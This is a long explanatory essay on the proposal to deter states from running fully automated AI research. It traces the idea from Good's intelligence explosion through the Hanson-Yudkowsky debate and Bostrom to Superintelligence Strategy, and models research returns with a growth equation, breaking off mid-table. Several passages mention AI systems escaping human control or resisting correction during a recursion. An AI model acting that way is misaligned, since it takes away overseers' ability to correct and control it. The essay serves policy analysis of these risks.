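# Why some strategists treat automated AI research, rather than model capability, as the trigger for deterrence between states

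## What does the argument claim?

People still do the research that makes AI systems more capable, with increasing help from the systems themselves. A small group of national security writers argues that one of the most dangerous steps in the competition between AI powers, chiefly the United States and China, would be to let AI systems do this research from start to finish without people. They argue that a state that did this might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could overcome, so its rivals should threaten in advance to stop it.

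The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the center, answered the paper's critics in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The essay emphasizes automated research more than the paper's summary does.

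### Research, threats and triggers

An AI model is a program that has learned its behavior from data. Leading AI companies train each new model on tens of thousands of specialized chips, and a full training run costs so much that they experiment mostly at small scale first. A researcher proposes an idea, such as a change to the model's internal design or a new way of rewarding good answers. Engineers turn it into code and try it on a small model, and someone judges from the results whether the gain would hold at a hundred times the size. Other people build the tests used to compare models, and a few senior staff decide which of the surviving ideas go into the next full run.

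AI research is unusual because its product can help do the research, which a chemist's new compound cannot. A new AI model can write code, run experiments and read results for its successor. Automation is partial while people still do or approve some of the tasks. Full automation would cover every task, including choosing the research direction and judging the results, so that no step would require a person.

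Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping what others think they are risking in order to influence what they do. A state making a deterrent threat names, or hints at, an act that the other side should refrain from and the response that will follow if it goes ahead. The act is the trigger, which diplomats more often call a red line. The response may punish the act, as nuclear retaliation would, or make it fail, so that the money spent attempting it is wasted.

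A government can deter rivals without defining its trigger exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja point to American generals who have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. The example is only suggestive, since rivals may have left the American power grid alone for other reasons, such as the trade they would lose.

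### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the 2025 paper's name for a deterrence regime in which states threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other could still strike back. The fear is that such a bid would produce superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain.

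The Center for AI Safety argued in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and could undermine everyone's if it loses control. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before anyone learns whether the state would keep control.

Hendrycks (2025) finds even a rival's *controlled* superintelligence alarming because it might give the rival a way around nuclear deterrence. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he concedes that complete power over the world would probably require this and calls it a high bar, but he worries that a state with vastly better AI scientists might do so with new weapons. He gave two examples in an episode of the Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier,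 Hendrycks and Patja, 2025): a missile defense good enough to blunt retaliation, and AI that reveals the position of nuclear submarines by making the oceans transparent. Promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

The threatened response is an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. Hendrycks said on the podcast that he thought physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because the lower rungs would be enough. The threat is mainly that a rival will make the project fail. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program, and they stress that it does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible. In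 their account, the threat is mutual because both superpowers' frontier data centers are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is lax.

The paper offers MAIM as both a forecast and advice, which Zvi Mowshowitz separates in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a long commentary on the paper. The forecast is that some rough version of MAIM is already the default, because any serious attempt at superintelligence will need big, obvious facilities that a rival could disrupt. The advice is that governments should deliberately make this situation safer by agreeing on the rungs of the escalation ladder, building data centers far from cities so that sabotage does not disrupt civilian life, and opening their projects to some inspection.

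Mowshowitz finds the forecast doubtful. The threat deters only if everybody believes that another major power takes superintelligence seriously, that it would really escalate to stop a rival, and that the escalation would either succeed or end in total war. He adds that superintelligence is much less clearly defined than a nuclear bomb, both in what it is and in where it begins. I think this difficulty makes a well-chosen trigger valuable. A "bid for dominance" is an intention, which governments cannot observe directly, so somebody has to name a specific act if they are to know what they are threatening each other about.

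### What counts as an intelligence recursion

Proponents say the trigger for deterrence is an intelligence recursion, which the 2025 paper defines as "fully autonomous" AI research and contrasts with today's research, where AI only assists people.

Under this definition, the research has to be autonomous but doesn't have to reach any particular speed. A programmer who asks a model to write a training script is doing AI-assisted research, and so is a company whose models write nearly all of its code while its staff choose the experiments. Neither counts as a recursion, however much faster the work goes.

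Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "intelligence recursion" from the broader and more traditional term "recursive self-improvement", though Mowshowitz treats the two as synonyms. Recursive self-improvement covers any AI that helps to make better AI, and it often brings to mind a single program that edits its own code. The 2025 paper describes a population of AIs that together design the next generation, which then takes over the work. This difference matters to a government trying to watch from outside. One program rewriting itself might need very little hardware, but a population of AI researchers running experiments needs a great many chips, which draw power and give off heat.

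On the podcast, Hendrycks estimated that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers. If it acquired a model that did AI research really well, he said, it could run 100,000 copies around the clock, each at a hundred times human speed. That would increase the supply of research labor at least fifty-thousandfold. The research itself would not necessarily speed up by as much, and the paper's own example supposes only a tenfold speedup.

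The definition describes an activity, not its result, so a recursion could produce less improvement than expected. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last and capability far exceeds the human level, the result is called an intelligence explosion, a term the statistician I. J. Good introduced in the 1960s. Deterrence aimed at recursion is meant to prevent the attempt, whether or not it would have led to an explosion.

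The word "autonomous" is somewhat vague. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line under which no AI should be able to improve itself or another AI unless people have explicitly approved the work and are helping with it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up that proposal and notes that the criteria for *meaningful* approval remain unclear. The 2025 definition has the same problem. If a company employed someone to click "approve" on four hundred experiments in a morning, that person could hardly be said to be directing the research.

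### Two companies with the same model

Proponents treat automated AI research, rather than model capability, as the trigger for deterrence. In an invented example, two companies in the same country, Harbor and Quarry, each hold an identical copy of the same model. Harbor sells access to customers, who use the model to draft contracts, repair software and schedule freight. Quarry has no customers. It runs 20,000 copies of the model as researchers, which propose ideas, test them and decide what goes into the next model. Quarry's employees have not chosen any experiments since the spring. When the next model is ready, copies of it replace the old researchers and start work on its successor.

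Suppose a rival government wants to decide when to step in. It could use a capability trigger, which depends on what a model can do, e.g. its score on a test of hacking skill. Harbor and Quarry have the same model and therefore the same score, so the government would have to treat the two companies alike. Or it could use a process trigger, which depends on what a project is doing, e.g. running AI research without people. Only Quarry is doing that, so Harbor wouldn't meet this trigger.

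Quarry can put people in charge of the experiments again and keep its model, which gets it back behind the line without destroying anything. Harbor can cross the line without building anything new, by moving chips from its customers to copies that do research. A government with a process trigger therefore has to know how a company is using its chips, which is a different intelligence problem from knowing how good its model is. Whether it is a harder problem is part of the debate over capability triggers.

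One of the better objections to MAIM comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They pointed out that a state loses its AI program whether it halts under threat or carries on and is attacked. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can tie their threats to especially risky ways of developing AI, such as recursion. Even a rival determined to reach superintelligence would then have some reason to choose a less risky route, whereas a threat against superintelligence itself would leave it no comparable alternative. This reply assumes that a government which believes it is in a race would still find the slower route attractive, which is far from certain.

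### The premises

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not set the argument out in numbered steps. Put together from the paper, the essay and the podcast, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI research feeds on its own output. Better models do better research, and better research produces better models.
2. Full automation removes the human limit. Once no step waits for a person, research can go at machine speed, and a project can add researchers by copying them.
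3. A small lead then grows into a decisive one. The first project to automate fully pulls away from the others before they can do the same.
4. Rivals have little time. Between the first signs of a recursion and the point at which intervention no longer helps, there may be only months.
5. So the process should be the trigger. Governments should threaten to answer the running of a recursion, and should not wait for the finished product.

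Premise 1 is already true to some degree wherever engineers use AI to build AI, and proponents do not treat that as grounds for sabotage. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If AI systems finish a week's worth of coding in an hour but then wait until Monday for a manager to choose between the results, the project still moves at the manager's pace. According to the argument, removing the manager removes this limit. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what it would mean to do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month.

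In premise 3, a lead is "decisive" if it lets one state impose its will on all the others. The 2025 paper calls this a "strategic monopoly". Critics had objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which seems too small a gap for a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the initial gap is a poor guide, since a country that had achieved recursion could scale up its research so much that it left the other behind. They cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage because AI systems can help to make smarter ones.

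Claims by two company heads with products to sell are weak evidence that this would happen. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states "cannot base their national security on the hope" that the companies are mistaken. On this reading, premise 3 does not have to be true, or even probable, as long as a rival government finds it too plausible to ignore. That makes the premise much easier to defend, but it also means that states could end up threatening each other over something that was never going to work.

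Premise 4 supports the argument only if a recursion is slow enough for rivals to act but too fast for them to wait and see. They could wait if it took decades to produce anything decisive, but if it took days, they couldn't carry out a threat in time and the trigger would be useless. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that it could take days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". On the podcast, Hendrycks described a process that might produce superintelligence about a year after it began.

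The last step goes from what would happen to what governments ought to do. It also assumes that governments can tell when a recursion is under way and that their threats are believable, which the first four premises do not establish. The proponents want to deter a state from running a recursion for itself, but they do not want to forbid recursion forever and to everyone. Hendrycks said that states might accept one under "more agreeable conditions", with clear sharing of the benefits or some multilateral arrangement, though he expected that to come much later.

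Proponents also fear that people could lose control of the AI systems during a recursion, when those systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with minimal human oversight. This is a separate reason to treat automated AI research as the trigger. It would hold even if premise 3 were false, because a loss of control would threaten the leader's allies as well as its rivals.

### How far the ranking is the proponents' own

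The 2025 paper presents automated AI research as one of several dangers from AI and doesn't quite rank it above the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss recursion in their chapter on loss of control, alongside the gradual erosion of human control and unleashed AI agents. They do call it a path to strategic monopoly. But their appendix lists autonomous AI research as one of three critical capabilities, with cyberattack and virology. There they present it as something a model can do, which is how capability triggers are described.

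The material that accompanied the paper supports the same reading. The executive summary says that states would sabotage an attempt at strategic monopoly, whatever technical route it took. The Center for AI Safety, explaining MAIM to general readers, wrote of "destabilizing AI projects" and did not mention recursion. In his post about the paper, Hendrycks highlighted superweapons when explaining why powerful states would refuse to fall far behind.

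On the podcast, Frazier suggested to Hendrycks that superhuman skill at hacking or at making biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks said it would depend. Biological skill would not necessarily prompt superpowers to sabotage each other, because it would mainly benefit terrorists, and the superpowers share an interest in keeping it from them. Some form of cyber capability might, and AI that could find submarines might well be more destabilizing. But when he described what states would act to deter, he described a process rather than a capability, in which someone starts running many copies of an AI researcher. He also said that it is often useful to talk about specific capabilities when discussing geopolitics. He seems to have held both views in March 2025 without feeling a need to choose between them.

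By September, Hendrycks had changed his position. He and Khoja call recursion, in which AIs engineer the next generation of AI, the most plausible path to AI dominance and "a specific activity worth deterring". They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were doing this work with full autonomy. They prefer this trigger to "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence), a term that people define in so many ways that a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat tied to it. They attribute the choice of recursion to the earlier paper, though its executive summary is somewhat less specific.

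Hendrycks and Khoja compare recursion with "AGI", which is an easy trigger to argue against. They do not compare it with a well-specified capability trigger, such as a defined level of performance at breaking into military networks, or say that a recursion would be more destabilizing than any model. They also allow that recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, in which case the inspections they propose could support other, earlier ones. The stronger thesis, that the process is more dangerous than any single model and is *the* act to deter, is a fair extension of the September essay but not a finding of the 2025 paper.

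Concern about automated AI research extends beyond people who favor deterrence. The scientists of 2024 drew their line at AI systems improving AI systems. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They believed that their companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would pose serious risks. Hendrycks and his co-authors share that worry and contributed the idea of responding to it with a threat of sabotage.

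## How did a theory about self-improving machines become a national security argument?

National security writers came late to the idea of AI that improves AI. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers had argued over it for decades, at first without mentioning governments, and had never settled whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. The strategists of 2024 and 2025 based their arguments on the view that it could.

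### A machine that designs a better machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) suggested in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC radio program The '51 Society, that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said the machines would improve their thinking by talking to one another. He did not suggest that they would design their successors, so he gave no particular reason for progress to speed up.

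I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He predicted that people would hand every problem of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work, and that the result might be utopia or extermination.

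The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The inference takes him three sentences, and it has five steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
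4. An "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. If people built the machine and it designs machines better than people do, it can presumably improve on itself at least once. The fourth step also requires each new machine to improve on a design that already beats the previous one, and nothing in the definition guarantees that the improvements will stay large or continue. Good wrote that this step would "unquestionably" follow, but most of the later argument was about it.

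Good also described a more capable machine than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at law and poetry could start the same process if it was good enough at designing machines. The deterrence proposal depends only on this narrower skill, which could make a recursion possible well before anyone builds the machine he described.

I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines does not involve a rival. He thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, with the caveat that it might not obey its makers. That caveat would apply equally to anyone who built the machine.

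### Could one project outrun the world?

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for several weeks about Good's fourth step on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts make up most of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an abrupt takeoff in which a single AI goes from unremarkable to able to take over the world, perhaps within weeks or hours. Hanson accepted that machines might transform the economy, but he doubted that one small group could do it while everyone else made no progress.

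Hanson tested the idea on an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells almost nothing, keeps its inventions to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until it is so far ahead that it can "take over the world". Hanson meant this as an implausible business plan, and he asked what it would take to convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of working. UberTool closely resembles Quarry, the invented AI company with no customers.

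Hanson compared self-improving AI to the 1960s laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engineers there built computing tools partly to help themselves build better ones. The tools spread widely, but the laboratory did not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved while the engineers kept the same brains, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would also improve the intelligence doing the design work.

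*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that a process able to significantly improve other processes should, once turned on itself, either stall or accelerate explosively. Yudkowsky thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. This argument is the closest precursor to the claim that full automation differs in kind from heavy assistance. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he expected a "discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory" as human researchers do. A government could not easily use that point as a trigger, because understanding happens inside a model and is hard to observe from outside.

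Hanson maintained his position in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013). He granted that an AI's ability to change its own design would be a new factor. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, he wrote, and overall growth had risen suddenly and stayed high only three times, so one more factor was unlikely to cause another such rise. Three cases are weak evidence for a rule, especially when the new factor is unlike any of the others, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a fourth.

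Hanson's objection fits some versions of the intelligence explosion theory better than others. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him on the "local" explosion he found very hard to believe, in which an AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big software innovation, and race ahead. An AI company that owns some of the largest data centers on earth isn't a small team in that sense, but the rest of his point still applies, since its competitors are also innovating and can copy or steal what it finds.

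In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky eventually put the question in a form that others could work on by asking what returns an AI gets from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. To take invented numbers, if an AI makes its successor 10% better at AI design and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain never gets much past 20%. If every improvement stays at 10%, the gains continue until something else runs out, such as chips. If each improvement also arrives sooner than the last, the result is the intelligence explosion that Good described.

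All three outcomes are recursive and differ only in their returns. Yudkowsky looked for evidence about those returns in several places, including the evolution of the human brain, and called the question an open problem. Economists have since built growth models around these returns.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over as the leading skeptic in 2018 (Alexander, 2022, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will have built a mediocre one and put it to work, so the world would see the acceleration coming for years. A gradual start has opposing effects on deterrence, because it gives rivals more time to react but also more time to catch up without attacking.

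### Governments join the race

Governments first entered the discussion as a reason why nobody could stop the process. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so large that a country that banned it would only ensure that another developed it first.

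Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, took up that claim in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He noted that an intelligence explosion might leave people no time to deliberate or supervise, and that several authors therefore wanted regulation to slow AI development. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat this, sometimes citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out to show how controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons.

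Two years later, he went further in an extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) imagined a state running an "AI Manhattan Project" so that it alone would have advanced AI for some months, or perhaps years, and using that time to set off an intelligence explosion. Its rivals might be only months behind but many technological generations less advanced. If research ran at ten times its former pace, for instance, a six-month gap would equal five years of ordinary progress.

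The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after its first test in 1945, but it did not turn that monopoly into permanent control. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, helped by espionage, and three more countries followed in 1952, 1960 and 1964. A speedup mattered to Shulman and Armstrong because they thought a large enough one would let a leading power make such a monopoly last. They thought this would take far less money and far fewer lives than it would have taken the United States in the 1940s.

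They were much less worried about AI weapons as such, because a state that lags slightly in drones can still use older arms, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack. They thought a lead of many generations was far more likely to let a state safely disarm its nuclear rivals than any one generation of technology was to be decisive against the one before it. They therefore ranked the process above any particular capability, fourteen years before MAIM and more plainly than *Superintelligence Strategy* does. But this ranking holds only if the explosion delivers a large speedup and rivals fail to steal the results.

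They also argued that states had more to gain from an arms control agreement on AI than from a nuclear one, because nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, whereas an intelligence explosion would endanger everyone through accident or domination. But a nuclear agreement is easier to verify, since inspectors can look for uranium and large, specialized equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so verification would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both. The world can also punish a country after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the punishment.

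If punishment comes too late, enforcement has to happen while the explosion is under way. Shulman and Armstrong did not draw that conclusion. One remedy they considered was for a state with a decisive advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone else, which would allow the next steps to go slowly. The economist James Miller described a harsher version in *Singularity Rising* (2012), which Tomasik (2013) quotes in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In Miller's version, the first nation to build such a machine could shut down its rivals' AI projects after winning the race. MAIM instead relies on sabotage by the countries that are behind, which have to act before the race ends.

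Tomasik also doubted that governments would leave the work to companies for long. He expected the American military to confiscate a promising private project unless the military was already ahead in secret. He thought a project might escape this mainly if an intelligence explosion happened before anyone realized what was going on, if the developers stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country that would shelter them.

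*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the race, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes the enmity between teams, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

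More teams and more enmity usually make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, more information about capabilities can do the same. Take two teams with full enmity, and let µ be 2, so that skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the model gives a zero chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own, the chance is one in three. If both teams' capabilities are public, the chance rises to five in twelve, about 42%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

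This looks like a problem for MAIM, which depends on states watching one another's projects. But teams in the model can respond to what they learn only by going faster or slower, while MAIM adds the option of sabotage. Whether transparency calms or inflames a race may depend on whether the threat of sabotage is believable, which can't be tested in a model without sabotage. Strategists who say that a rival's controlled superintelligence would be as intolerable as an uncontrolled one are describing a world where e is at or near 1, the value at which the race in the model is most dangerous.

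The paper describing the model mentions nations only once, as possible parties to trust-building. It also assumes, citing Good among others, that the first AI will be extremely powerful, a claim Hanson and Yudkowsky had earlier spent weeks debating.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, reopened the question in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged much clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that a project's chance of gaining one depended on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades, several projects would probably advance side by side, and none would get far enough ahead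 to gain a decisive advantage. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could lead to either outcome.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on a moderate takeoff, because rivals must have both time and reason to sabotage a leading AI project. But Bostrom thought a single winner was far from assured in a moderate takeoff. The speed that makes sabotage a practicable threat therefore also makes it less certain that one state would dominate, which is the danger the threat is meant to prevent.

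### From winning the race to stopping it

For a decade this literature had few readers in defense ministries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did more than anyone to change that with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that a company could then run millions of copies and make a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

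From this he concluded that the United States and its allies had to get there first. He wanted the leading companies to guard their secrets far more closely against Chinese espionage, and he expected the American government to take charge of the final stage of the work. He also argued for a comfortable lead for safety reasons, because a country that is well ahead can spend some months making its systems safe without being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the safety argument, since the leading team in its model takes more care as its lead grows. But the model doesn't include a rival that would rather wreck the leader's project than lose to it.

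In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended funding a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Shulman and Armstrong had used the Manhattan Project comparison to describe what might go wrong. The commission's goal was a capability, AI at least as good as people across all kinds of thinking, and its recommendation did not depend on whether machines or people did the research.

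Four months later, Hendrycks and his co-authors published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that self-accelerating research could bring one state overwhelming power, but rejected the crash program that he and the commission wanted. They argued that advocates of such a program assume rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of extinction, when they could act to prevent it. If the advantage is as large as those advocates say, Beijing and Washington each have every reason to sabotage the other's project.

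The two positions share a premise and differ mostly over what a rival will do. Aschenbrenner treats China chiefly as a thief and a competitor, so he recommends tighter security and faster development. The 2025 paper treats China as a potential saboteur, and tighter security will not hide a data center. The paper's case against racing therefore depends on an assumption that Good's inference never needed, which is that the rival government also finds the explosion plausible. If Beijing dismissed the idea as science fiction, that case would be much weaker, even if the idea were correct.

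### What became of Good's machine

Good wrote about a single machine, and Yudkowsky's early posts mostly did too. Shulman and Armstrong mentioned that more computing power would let AIs run faster or "proliferate very numerous copies", beyond what people could supervise in detail. By 2025 the argument was mainly about the copies. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) still starts from Good, but estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could read roughly 100 million words a day. Hanson had expected something closer to this large, interchangeable workforce, since he thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains, run as software. The modern argument follows Yudkowsky's side of their debate in placing the workforce inside one project.

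The forecast of self-improving AI could become a trigger for deterrence once it described a population of automated researchers rather than a single machine. Shulman and Armstrong had seen little hope of verification because AI research seemed to need so little equipment. But a population of automated researchers needs a data center, which a government could monitor and threaten.

The change in who poses the danger had more to do with politics than engineering. Good asked whether the machine would be docile. Lermen similarly worries that misaligned systems might resist correction and that people might be unable to regain control. On that view, the country running the research is in as much danger as any other and has its own reason to stop. Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also take loss of control seriously, but they give equal or greater prominence to the danger of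 a machine that works perfectly for the wrong government. That danger gives a rival a reason to interfere but gives the leading country no reason of its own to hold back, so a threat from outside has to provide one.

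## How could automated research accelerate itself?

Economists have studied Yudkowsky's question about the returns to self-improvement using a growth equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe research in general. The equation gives a condition under which AI research would keep speeding up without new chips or staff. The argument for deterrence does not require this condition to hold, because a project could get far ahead of its rivals without meeting it.

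### The growth equation

The quantity that grows is software efficiency, written A, which measures how much useful work a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. The growth rate of A is

g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

The other symbols are:

- R is research effort, the amount of work that researchers put in, whether they are people or AI systems.
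- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by only about 41%, because many of the extra researchers repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort increases.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

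Ideas get harder to find because each one can be discovered only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already made.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI systems take over all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting k absorb the difference in units, gives

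g = k · A^λ · A^(−β) = k · A^(λ−β)

Making software more efficient now raises the growth rate by adding researchers and lowers it by using up easy ideas. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, i.e. if r = λ/β is more than 1.

The returns to software research, written r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.2, doubling effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, it yields slightly too little, so progress continues but slows. At r = 1, growth is steady and exponential. Lermen uses this case as a simple model of automated research, and notes that it assumes AI researchers can overcome slow experiments, finite data, limited hardware and diminishing returns to ideas.

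### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after the handover takes one month, and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The tenth takes 16 days, and all ten together take about 7.5 months. According to the equation, the doubling times would keep shrinking until A became infinite after about 15 months. That can't happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop the process first.

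If λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The tenth takes nearly two months, and all ten together take about 14 months.

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Lermen cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has recently halved about every eight months. At that pace, ten doublings of efficiency would take more than six and a half years. A project with r = 0.8 would complete them in 14 months, and in that time a rival still working at the old pace would improve its software less than fourfold.

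So a project could outrun its rivals in a year or so without an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues also claim, without the mathematics, that recursive improvement could outpace rivals even if it isn't explosive, and might enable technological dominance.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the first doubling takes one month. If it took four months, ten doublings would take 30 months at r = 1.2 and 56 at r = 0.8, and rivals would have years to respond. When AI takes over, the growth rate has to jump eightfold, from one doubling in eight months to one in a single month. In the equation, that takes 32 times as much research effort if λ is 0.6, and about 180 times as much if λ is 0.4. The new AI workforce has to supply this extra effort before any feedback has had time to work.

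### Ten thousand copies and a tenfold speedup

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Running 10,000 copies of it would provide the labor of a million people. Even if these copies achieved "only a tenfold speedup overall", they would condense a decade of AI development into a year.

If a million researchers would speed up research only tenfold, returns to adding researchers must diminish very steeply. OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers by Hendrycks's own estimate, so a million is 5,000 times as many. If research speed scales as the size of the workforce to the power λ, a tenfold speedup implies a λ of about 0.27, so each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by only about 20%. At λ = 0.6, the same workforce would speed it up more than 160-fold.

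The paper assumes the tenfold figure without deriving it. The figure looks cautious if research needs only researchers. If the copies would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments, it may be about right or even generous, and the low λ then roughly accounts for the chip shortage.

The decade of progress also fits into a year only if the speedup lasts, which depends on β. If β is 0.27 as well, r is 1 and the project stays ten times as fast as before. If β is 0.5, r is about 0.54 and the speedup fades. Starting from eight-month doublings, the project would then make about five years of ordinary software progress in its first year and need about four years to complete the decade. But even five years of progress would be a large lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

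### Estimates of the returns

Economists can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates for some time, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Tadepalli makes the calculation with recent data. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives 1.07. The efficiency figure gives most weight to the computing power needed to run models, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support.

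Forethought, a research organization, published two influential papers on the question in 2025. The first is by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and the follow-up is by Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had surveyed methods for estimating research returns in 2024, and Ho returned to the subject with Parker Whitfill a year later. Tadepalli collects the results:

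| Estimate | What it draws on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Pace of improvement in several domains, relative to growth in inputs | none given | 1–4 |
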